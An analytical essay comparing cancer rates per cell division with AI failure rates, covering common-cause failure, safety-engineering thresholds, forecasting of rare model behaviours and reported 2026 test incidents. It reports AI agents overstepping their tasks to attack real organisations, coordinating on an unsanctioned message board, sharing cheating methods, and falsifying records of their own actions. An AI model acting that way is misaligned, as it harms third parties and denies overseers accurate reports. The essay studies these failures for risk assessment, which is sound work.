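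*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the essay is too pessimistic because it seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness would win if they were assumed to be only 95 percent selfish. A small concern for others can be enough to prevent a harmful act when the harm falls on many people. Suppose an action earns someone $100 and costs a thousand neighbours $3 each. If that person weighs each neighbour's loss at a twentieth of their own, the total harm counts as $150, which is more than the gain, so they will refrain.

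This works as long as the concern for others lasts. In Alexander's example, however, art disappears because the rats that make it leave fewer survivors, whatever their motives. A little generosity therefore helps only if something protects the generous from losing to competitors, as shared descent protects cells that give up reproduction. For AI, laws or customers who reward safe systems might provide that protection. Without it, a more selfish AI might replace one that began 5 percent unselfish.

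### Where the disagreement lies

Optimists and pessimists disagree very little about the biology. Both can accept that cancer is extremely rare per cell division and common in old age. The main open question between these writers is what starts a cancer. If Levin and his co-authors are right that the decisive event is a cell's disconnection from the body's electrical network, the number of cell divisions does not fully measure exposure, because a cell could lose its connection between divisions. Lyons and colleagues cite evidence that physical barriers between cells can promote tumours without any earlier genetic change.

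Mutations still clearly matter a great deal, as colon cancer in people who inherit an APC mutation shows. Lyons and colleagues list mutations among the causes of disconnection, so their account allows for this. A different theory of cancer might change the estimated rate per division, but it would be very unlikely to turn an optimist into a pessimist.

The comparison with AI divides people much more. They do not even agree about what corresponds to a cell.

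| | What corresponds to the cells | What corresponds to the body | What corresponds to cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum writer | People | Human civilisation | A superintelligence |
| Softmax and Shear | AI systems and people | The group they form together | An AI that tries to expand without limit |
| Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* | Competitors of any kind | The society they belong to | Sacrificing a shared value to get ahead |
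| Lyons and colleagues | Any agents that affect one another | The collective they could form | Harm that an agent cannot regulate |

Each choice changes what the division count could mean. If people are the cells and a superintelligence is the tumour, the low cancer rate represents how rarely anyone builds something dangerous, and cell biology provides no evidence about that. If AI systems are the cells, the rate represents how rarely one goes wrong, and the objection about shared genes applies in full. Miller's version compares genes with brains, so it doesn't involve cells.

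The theory in Lyons and colleagues is a poor fit for one common fear about AI. A cancer cell has smaller goals than a healthy one, and it is dangerous because it ignores everything beyond its own growth. Many people who worry about superintelligence instead expect an AI with very large goals that conflict with human ones. Shear tries to cover this case by describing any AI that aims to become the single dominant power as cancerous, but such an AI would resemble a tumour only in its growth. Reconnecting it to the people around it would not obviously help if it already took them into account and had different goals.

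Today's AI systems may also be unable to develop anything like cancer, if their parts have too little autonomy. Moreddu and Levin regard this lack of autonomy as a limitation, and they propose computing systems that borrow from cancer, for example by spreading tasks to new machines when a central server fails. The drawbacks they list include tasks that multiply out of control and programs that drain resources from their neighbours. On their account, engineers might introduce cancer-like failures while making machines more capable. Shear's programme of building large agents out of smaller ones would have to deal with the same risk.

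Much of the remaining disagreement is about stakes. Most of these writers could accept both that AI alignment can succeed on an enormous scale and that some AI systems will become misaligned. They disagree about whether anyone could detect and repair the failures, and whether a single failure could be enough to lose everything. Shear compares the failures of his preferred approach to cancer and still prefers it, presumably because he thinks a group with a working immune system can survive them. Miller focuses mainly on the failures that came before evolution's long record of success, because he does not expect people to get many attempts.

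## Which figure is the right analogue for AI safety?

The answer depends on what in AI corresponds to the cell and what corresponds to the body. If a firm wants to know how often its AI system makes a serious mistake, the relevant figure is the cancer rate per cell division, because each use of the system resembles a division. Lifetime risk is closer for someone who fears that one AI failure could destroy civilisation, since that failure would resemble a death from cancer. But civilisation might also survive the loss of many AI deployments, as a species survives the deaths of its members. Neither figure fits that case, which calls for an estimate of how often cancer ends a whole species.

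### Three mappings

| Question | Cell division | Body | Species | Figure that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How reliable is a component? | One action by an AI system | The system over its working life | Not needed | Rate per division |
| Could one failure destroy civilisation? | One action by any AI system | Civilisation | None, since there is only one civilisation | Lifetime risk |
| Could failures in some deployments bring down the rest? | One action by an AI system | One deployment | Civilisation | How often cancer ends a species |

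Suppose a company uses an AI system to answer a billion emails a year, and one reply in ten million does real damage. The company can expect about 100 damaging replies a year. Each one harms a customer but leaves the system running, so the company can estimate the total harm from just the failure rate per action, the number of emails, and the average harm done by a damaging reply.

The denominator is as hard to choose for AI as it was for the body, because most AI actions, such as correcting someone's spelling, can't do serious harm. If only one action in a thousand could, the failure rate among those actions would be a thousand times the rate among all actions. The whole-body figure and the figure for colon stem cells differ by about the same factor. A developer could therefore quote a very low failure rate just because its system does mostly harmless work.

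If civilisation is the body, one uncontained failure outweighs any number of successful actions, so lifetime risk is the right kind of figure. A failure that destroys civilisation is more like dying of cancer than being diagnosed with it, so the 17 percent lifetime risk of death is a closer match than the 39 percent risk of diagnosis.

Neither figure is an estimate of the danger from AI, because civilisation may have far more or far fewer chances to fail than a body has. Civilisation also has no known lifespan, so its risk has to be stated over a specific period. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years.

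A hospital's diagnostic system or a bank's trading agent could also count as a body, with civilisation as the species. If 39 percent of such deployments failed badly at some point, their operators would have a great deal to repair, but civilisation would survive as long as the failures were independent. With 1,000 deployments, the chance that all would fail is 0.39¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁴⁰⁹. Ordinary cancer also arises independently in each body, so it does not threaten a large species. Cancer becomes that kind of threat mainly when it can pass from one body to another.

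### Cancers that leave the body

In Tasmanian devils, dogs and some sea creatures, including shellfish, cancer cells can move to another animal and grow there. Transmissible cancers are extremely rare in people, and *Cancer as a Form of Runaway Polarization* reports that doctors have so far seen them only in patients with altered immune systems.

*The ecology and evolution of wildlife cancers* describes the decline of the Tasmanian devil, a meat-eating marsupial, as the clearest and best documented case of a cancer shrinking a population. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* reports that Tasmania had an estimated 130,000 to 150,000 devils in the early 1990s. Photographs from 1996 show devils in the north-east of the island with what appear to be large tumours on their faces. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (McCallum and Jones, 2006) reports that by 2005 the tumours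 occurred across more than half of the species' range.

*The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) traces this cancer to the cells of a single female devil. Devils spread it by biting one another in fights over food and mates, and it kills nearly every devil that catches it. At nine infected sites, the number of devils fell by an average of 77 percent.

Early models predicted extinction because they assumed that the disease spread mainly through contacts that continue however few devils remain, such as those during the mating season. Such a disease does not slow as the population shrinks. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* likewise predicted further collapse, "if not complete extinction", unless conservationists could establish and protect tumour-free populations.

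Devils still live throughout their range, and Storfer and colleagues give several reasons. The disease develops slowly enough that infected females can often breed once more, and there is no evidence that mothers pass it to their young. Devils with many tumours have less contact with others. The disease also spreads more slowly where devils are less crowded. Devils have evolved in response to it, and some tumours now shrink without treatment. For two of the tumour lineages, the average number of new infections from each infected devil has fallen from about 3.5 to about 1.

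In one simulation of a Tasmanian devil population over 100 years, the devils died out in 21 percent of runs. In a newer model, which lets devils and tumours evolve together, they died out in 23 percent. Storfer and colleagues compare the newer model's 77 percent survival rate with 57 percent in the earlier one, but the 57 percent leaves out runs in which devils and tumours both survived. Storfer and colleagues conclude that this cancer is unlikely to make the species extinct, and that devils are also unlikely to return to their former numbers. A second transmissible cancer is now spreading among devils, and nobody yet knows how dangerous it is to the species.

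The losses among dogs and shellfish are less well documented. Dogs are still very numerous, so their transmissible cancer has not threatened the species. *In vitro competition between two transmissible cancers* explains that research on wild animals lags behind because predators often eat the sick ones and others die unseen.

No species is known to have died out from cancer, so the recorded figure is zero. The true figure is probably low, but a survey of living animals cannot include a species that cancer destroyed. Tasmanian devils also show how far cancer can reduce a population without wiping it out. An equivalent loss of AI deployments might be a disaster even if civilisation survived it.

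Recovery depended partly on genetic variation among the devils. They have little, but enough for some to resist the disease better than others and pass on that resistance. Deployments that all run the same AI model lack this source of resilience, although their operators can replace the model much faster than a species can evolve.

### How many occasions, how far, and can anyone repair it?

Four questions help decide which figure is the better analogue: how many opportunities for failure there are, how far one failure spreads, whether people can repair it, and whether failures are independent.

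Whether a low failure rate is reassuring depends on the number of actions. Suppose an AI system does something seriously harmful once in a billion actions. Someone who asks it for 100 actions a day over ten years has about a 0.04 percent chance of encountering a failure. A million such users would together encounter about 365. An individual user can reasonably judge the system by its rate per action, but a regulator responsible for all the users needs to consider the total number of failures.

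A total of 365 failures is tolerable if each affects one user, but may not be if any of them can affect everyone. A tumour grows when its own cells divide, and it does not normally make the healthy cells around it malignant. But AI agents can persuade other agents to join them, so one failure may spread to systems that were working properly.

The economist Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, finds evidence of this in an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used a shared message board to exchange passwords and methods of breaking in. One agent passed a later agent with the same task its notes on how to cheat in a test and a mistaken belief about how the test was scored. The later agent accepted the belief and began organising hundreds of others. Chassang compares this to bacteria, which can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated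 bacteria as well as to their descendants.

A failure rate measured on isolated agents would miss this kind of spread. Chassang studies the long-run effect in a model where agents grow hops or barley, trade to make beer, and then decide how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. Agents that send less grow faster. To resist them, "enforcers" share a fraction *s* of their beer and refuse to trade with selfish agents. Now and then a random change turns an enforcer into a selfish agent, or the reverse. If such changes are very rare and equally likely in both directions, a population of *m* agents spends almost all its time consisting of one type only, and the time with enforcers and the time with selfish agents are in the ratio

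(1 − *s*)ᵐ⁻¹ to 1

With ten agents that share half their beer, the ratio is 1 to 512, and it does not depend on the rate of random changes. Making the changes ten times rarer would delay a selfish takeover, but the population would still spend the same share of its time in that state over the long run. When failures can spread and nobody outside the population corrects them, a low failure rate per action mainly delays the takeover.

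Chassang also ran the game with 100 agents based on a language model. People received 22 and 27 percent of the beer under two versions of enforcement, and 33 percent under a more flexible version in which agents enforced the rules strictly only while sharing was common. Even in the flexible version, sharing declined over time. The game shows that the rules for dealing with other agents can matter as much as each agent's starting principles. It is not a forecast, because it assumes that agents can read one another's principles and that people have no control once it starts.

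Lifetime risk is the figure that matters when any single failure would be fatal, but not when every failure can be repaired. Suppose an operator expects an average of ten failures a year, occurring independently. If each can be repaired, the operator makes about ten repairs a year. If any one would be fatal, the chance of getting through the year is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000.

An AI failure can be easier to repair than a cancer. Surgeons have to find every malignant cell, whereas a company that controls all the copies of a model can switch them off together. The company loses this advantage if someone has stolen the model or if it has published the model for others to run. It also has to notice the failure before the damage becomes permanent. The component mapping usually fits repairable failures in systems that one operator controls. The mapping with civilisation as the body is the right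 one for a failure that nobody can reverse, even if the failure begins in a single deployment.

### Common-cause failure

The compounding formula used earlier assumes that failures are independent. Consider a million copies of an AI system, each with a one in a billion chance of failing during a year for reasons of its own. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

or 0.1 percent. The chance that all of them fail is one in 10⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is zero for any practical purpose.

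Now suppose the copies share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that the weights contain a flaw that makes every copy fail under conditions they will all meet. Then the chance that all the copies fail together is 1 percent, whether there are ten copies or ten billion.

| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
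|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one copy fails | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that all copies fail | Practically zero | 1% |
| Average number of failed copies | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| Effect of running ten times as many copies on the chance of any failure | About ten times higher | None |

Making each copy of an AI model a thousand times more reliable would almost eliminate independent failures but leave a flaw shared by all copies as likely as before. A long record of good behaviour doesn't rule out such a flaw if the conditions that trigger it have not yet occurred. In that case, a million copies running well for a year provide an amount of evidence closer to one successful trial than to a million.

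Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many units fail at once because they share a flaw. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of such a failure from the coupling factors that make that cause affect several units. For copies of an AI model, the root cause might be an error in training, and the shared weights would be the coupling factor.

A common model of these failures uses a number, beta (β), for the fraction of a unit's failures that strike all the units together. Suppose an aircraft has three computers, any one of which can fly it, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 0.001³, or one in a billion. If β is just 1 percent, that chance is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, and adding a fourth identical computer would hardly reduce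 it.

The same arithmetic applies to using several AI models instead of one. Ten models with independent 1 percent chances of a serious flaw would have a 9.6 percent chance that at least one was flawed, but only a one in 10²⁰ chance that all were. If β were 10 percent, perhaps because their developers used similar training data and methods, the chance that all ten were flawed would be about 0.1 percent. Using ten models instead of one would then reduce the risk of total failure tenfold. It would also make some failure more likely, so it would be worthwhile only if one model's failure doesn't spread to the others.

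The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the American aviation regulator, counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent. It also tells designers to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure the result is not catastrophic. By this standard, a thousand copies of one AI model checking one another's work would probably count as one safeguard.

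Real copies may fall between the two extremes, since they receive different instructions and see different things. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent called the attack "clearly unethical" and decided not to take part. If that agent ran on the same model as those that joined in, its refusal means β was below 1, but we can't tell from one refusal how far below.

The body's cells can share a flaw too, such as the inherited mutation behind familial adenomatous polyposis. But the colon cells that carry it do not all become malignant at once, because they need further mutations that take years to accumulate. This gives doctors time to monitor the colon or remove it. A flaw in the weights shared by many copies of a model might cause failures without any further step, so the cancer rate per cell division is a particularly poor guide to the risk that many copies fail together.

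### Failure on demand or failure per hour

Safety engineers have long faced a similar choice of figure. The international standard IEC 61508 groups electronic safety systems by how often the equipment they protect needs them. Lundteigen and Rausand explain the reasoning in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. An emergency shutdown system is rarely needed, and a fault in it does no harm until it is, so engineers measure the probability that it fails on demand. A railway signalling system works all the time, and any dangerous failure may lead directly to an accident, so engineers measure its failure rate per hour.

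The standard sets the dividing line at one demand a year. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the following levels for IEC 61511, a version of the standard for the process industries.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
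| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns match for a system that faces about one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a one in 10,000 chance of failure at a single yearly demand is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. At higher demand rates the columns diverge, because

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

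Lundteigen and colleagues work through an example from a gas plant. When the pressure in a drum gets too high, an electronic system has to open a valve and release gas to be burned. A mechanical backup opens if the electronics fail. Both may fail together no more than once in 10,000 years. With two demands a year, the electronic system may fail no more than once in 200 demands. With twenty demands a year, the limit is once in 2,000, which raises the requirement from level 2 to level 3.

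Engineers start with the total risk they will accept and work back to how likely the system can be to fail each time it is needed, whereas most arguments about cancer go in the opposite direction. Engineers can't judge whether a failure rate of one in 200 is good enough until they know how often the plant will need the system.

The example also shows that finding and repairing faults sooner reduces risk. The electronic system breaks about four times per million hours, and nobody notices until a test or a real demand. Testing it every 2,439 hours, about 3.6 times a year, keeps its average probability of failure on demand at one in 200. Testing it every 244 hours reduces this to one in 2,000, although the parts break just as often. Lundteigen and colleagues warn, however, that very frequent tests are impractical and wear out the equipment.

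AI safety measures come in both kinds. A filter that blocks requests for help building weapons resembles an emergency shutdown system. If the filter misses one request in 1,000 and receives two a year, it will miss one every 500 years on average. If attackers send two million a year, it will miss about 2,000. Attackers can also reuse any wording that works, so the misses would not be independent. An AI agent that runs a power grid continuously is more like railway signalling, so failures per hour would be the natural measure.

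Aviation's best-known limit, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, was derived from a total, like the gas plant's requirement. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains that in the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight-hours, about 10 percent of them involving aircraft systems. Regulators aimed to reduce the rate of systems accidents to one in ten million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 separate failure conditions that could kill people, and divided the target equally among them, which gave each condition a limit of one in a billion flight-hours.

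The FAA describes a failure that meets this standard as one not expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type, so the fleet corresponds to the species. If 2,000 aircraft each fly for 50,000 hours, a failure at the limit of one in a billion hours has about a 10 percent chance of occurring in the fleet. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about ten accidents. Air travel can survive ten accidents, which is why a rate per flight-hour works for aviation. The same rate would be unacceptable for a machine that ran for as many hours and whose first accident could destroy civilisation.

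### What proposed AI risk thresholds use

Most AI developers use capability thresholds instead of limits in either form. These are levels of ability, such as giving useful help with making biological weapons, at which a model needs extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts them with the limits that other industries state as probabilities. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A capability threshold mainly identifies harm that a model could do. It does not give the probability of that harm, which also depends on who has access to the model and how well others are prepared.

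Some developers specify how severe a harm they mean. The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, focuses on events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It covers requests that carry a "non-trivial" risk of such an event but doesn't put a number on that risk, so the evaluation gave it a score of zero for quantitative risk tolerance. As of September 2026, threshold definitions were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Terms such as "meaningful uplift" refer to the right danger but are too vague to enforce consistently.

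*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes limits that combine the likelihood and severity of harm. Developers would use them mainly to set capability thresholds, since capabilities are easier to measure than risk. They would not base decisions on risk estimates alone, because the estimates are still unreliable and developers have an incentive to make them low. This compromise seems sensible until the estimates become reliable, but it leaves open what probability of harm a developer should aim for.

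Other industries don't use a single figure. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the country and the activity. A limit also has to specify which risks it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each 30 in a million. The regulator replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total.

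The same addition applies to AI developers. If a regulator allowed each of ten companies a one in a million yearly risk of some disaster, the public would face a risk of about ten in a million, assuming the companies' risks were independent. A limit for each company treats the company as the body in the cancer analogy, but if one disaster could destroy civilisation, only a limit on the total risk protects it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that measuring risk over twelve months would suit the business year, but notes that this would miss an attack that takes several years to prepare.

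In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from an acceptable risk of nuclear meltdown of one in ten million a year. For extinction, the worst case for AI, he suggests an acceptable risk between one in 100 million and one in a billion, because it would be much worse than a meltdown. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

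That conclusion implies a present risk of about 0.1 percent a year, if his limit for extinction is also yearly. The same article reports that three technology executives put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent. Spread over a century, 10 percent is about 0.1 percent a year, which fits Russell's multiple. Spread over ten years, the executives' estimates come to about 1 to 3 percent a year, or ten to nearly thirty times the risk his multiple implies. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the period it covers.

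Russell's limit applies to civilisation as a whole, as the cancer rate per person applies to a whole body, and that is the right scale for extinction. His numbers are a judgement, and one could argue for a much stricter limit, since extinction is far more than a hundred times worse than a meltdown. No one could confirm from experience that AI meets even his limit, because that would take hundreds of millions of years without a disaster. Aircraft designers face a smaller version of this problem and solve it partly by combining parts that they can show fail independently, which is difficult to show for copies of one model. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", which would allow a rate per action for minor harms and a limit on the total risk for extinction.

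Many developers instead use marginal risk, the amount of risk a new model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that they use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. It warns that this approach can let total risk grow unnoticed. If each new model were 10 percent riskier than the last, every release might look acceptable compared with the one before, but after twenty releases the risk would be almost seven times as high. Measuring the increase is reasonable for harms that already exist, such as cyberattacks, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends it for them if developers state the increase in absolute terms. But if civilisation could not recover from a single failure, it would still need to know the total risk.

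## How often do AI systems fail, counted both ways?

The total risk depends on how many chances AI systems have to fail and how likely they are to fail at each one. The number of chances is now comparable to the number of cell divisions in a human body. The failure rate is much harder to estimate because it varies with the model, the task and the safeguards.

### The number of chances

AI companies measure use in tokens, the units of data that a model processes. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said the company was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026. At that pace, Google's models take about three months to process ten quadrillion tokens, as many as the cell divisions in a human lifetime.

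A newer figure covers only the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Google's models. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the API handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, or about 1.4 quadrillion a month. In May it handled 19 billion a minute, roughly a quarter of Google's total. If Google's total has grown at the same rate since then, it is now about 5.4 quadrillion a month.

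The table applies the two cancer rates worked out earlier to the May total, as if Google's models failed as rarely as cell divisions lead to cancer. The rates are one in 20 quadrillion for all cell divisions and one in 24 trillion for stem-cell divisions in the colon.

| What counts as one event | Events a month | Failures at one in 20 quadrillion | Failures at one in 24 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
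| A token | 3.2 quadrillion | One every 6 months | About 130 a month |
| A reply of 1,000 tokens | 3.2 trillion | One in 520 years | One every 7.5 months |
| An agent's task of a million tokens | 3.2 billion | One in 520,000 years | One in 625 years |

A single token rarely does harm by itself, so a reply or a task is usually the more sensible event to count. But an agent on a long task may take thousands of actions, several of which could do damage. Google's count covers tokens the models read as well as those they write, so the number of replies is probably lower than assumed in the table.

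Many of these tokens also carry little risk. Some go into the summaries in Google's search results, which more than 2.5 billion people see each month. By May, Google's developers were also using more than three trillion tokens a day in their AI coding tools, where a mistake can do more damage than a poor search summary. At one failure in 20 quadrillion tokens, those tools alone would fail about once every 18 years.

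The number of chances to fail is also growing fast. Google's monthly total grew about 330-fold in two years, from 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024. If the models had become 100 times more reliable per token, they would still have failed more than three times as often each month. API use alone has more than quadrupled since the autumn of 2025, when Google (2025) reported seven billion tokens a minute. To keep failures from becoming more frequent, AI developers would have to improve reliability as fast as demand grows, without the many generations that large animals had to evolve defenses against cancer.

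### Forecasting failures from a small test

A developer can try only a tiny fraction of these queries before releasing a model. If 1,000 test queries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.3 percent, because at that rate 1,000 queries have a 5 percent chance of producing none. Showing by the same standard that the rate is below one in 20 quadrillion would take about 60 quadrillion queries without a failure. If each query used 1,000 tokens, Google would need more than 1,500 years to process that many at its May rate.

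In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to get more information from each test query. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. The researchers call the chance of the bad answer the query's elicitation probability. Two queries that were both refused in a test can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the higher one is a sign of risk that the refusals don't show.

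Most of the danger usually comes from a few queries with high elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. For example, the most failure-prone 1 percent of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least *Q*(100). In a deployment of *n* queries, about one should be at or above *Q*(*n*), so *Q*(*n*) can be used to forecast the highest elicitation probability in that deployment.

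To forecast it, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They then assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* is negative. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect this. They find *a* and *b* by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Solving for ψ and converting it back to a probability gives

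−ln *Q*(*n*) = *Cn*⁻ᵏ

where *C* is e raised to the power *b*/*a*, and *k* is −1/*a*.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most failure-prone 1 percent each have at least a one in a million chance of producing a bad answer, and the top 0.1 percent have at least a one in 10,000 chance. If *Q* is that minimum chance, −ln *Q* falls by a third between the two groups, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the formula, it falls by another third each time the number of queries rises tenfold. The forecast chance that the worst query produces a bad answer is therefore about 0.2 percent among 10,000 queries, 1.7 percent among 100,000 and 6.5 percent among a million.

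The method can also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when users ask each query once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the compounding formula from the cancer calculations, except that each event has its own probability. The combined probability can be high even if no single query is dangerous.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used another model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base version of each. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer per substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they then forecast the highest probability that any query among 10,000 to 90,000 others would have of producing the harmful answer.

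The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent with 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model, and the simpler method underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

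Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it questions with two possible answers, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. Where no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the method's forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, a modest improvement on the simpler method's 18. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

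They tested forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. They expect the method to work for billions of queries too, because that is only a little further on a logarithmic scale. But Google's 3.2 trillion replies a month are about three billion times the number of queries in a 1,000-query test, and a line fitted to ten points is a weak basis for extrapolating that far.

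The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. But attackers change their questions when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with data from the live system, which would catch some of these changes. The method would be harder to apply to agents. Researchers can ask for a short reply hundreds of times to estimate an elicitation probability, but that many attempts become very expensive if each one takes an agent several days.

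### Ten runs in 122

Tests of agents therefore tend to involve fewer attempts. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet.

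| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall rate of 8 percent depends on how many runs each model had, and does not describe any single model well. The samples are also small. If the runs were independent, nine failures in 43 would be consistent with a true rate from 11 to 35 percent, and one in 35 with a rate from 0.5 to 14 percent. Even the five models with no failures could have an average rate of up to about 7 percent.

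The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 separate failures.

As with cancer, the failure rate depends on which event is counted. Suppose each run consisted of 1,000 steps. Nineteen actions in 122,000 steps would be one in about 6,400, which sounds far safer than one run in twelve. Someone responsible for a series of runs would want to know the chance that at least one goes wrong. If each run independently has a 21 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is slightly over 50 percent in three runs and about 90 percent in ten.

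AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to find out what the models could do. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet to act against real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

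A second independent organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This makes it less likely that the failures came only from how AISI ran its test, but it does not help estimate how common they are.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

The attack on Hugging Face, which Chassang used as evidence that failures can spread between agents, took place on a much larger scale. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of those later took part in the attack. Two staff members of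 METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

These numbers give several participation rates.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in the test | Tens of thousands | About 0.7 to 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

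The first rate could help predict how many agents in a similar test might join an attack under the same conditions. It is little help in predicting what an agent does after it finds the others. If each agent had a 2 percent chance of joining, independently of the rest, only about 11 of the 533 would have joined, but at least 480 did.

Some of this difference comes from which agents found the board. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were already looking for a way to cheat, so they were probably more likely to join an attack. But the timing suggests that the agents also influenced one another. After one agent posted a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed that it worked, hundreds abandoned other projects and joined the attack.

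The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because it might help the group find a way to cheat and partly because they generally tended to help other agents. Testing one agent at a time could reveal its willingness to cheat, but not how it would respond to hundreds of others doing the same.

Agents that share a model, a faulty task and a message board have several causes of failure in common. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed that researchers conducting such investigations ask whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs. If it does, every copy of the trained model would carry the same tendency.

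The failure rate also depends on what counts as failure. METR used an AI classifier to look for agents that wanted to tamper with the records of their own actions, and found clear interest in at least 20 percent of agents in a set of about 1,300 transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the test, came to around 50 percent. About 7 percent of the agents falsified part of their records. All three figures describe the same incident, and any of them could be reported as the rate of deception.

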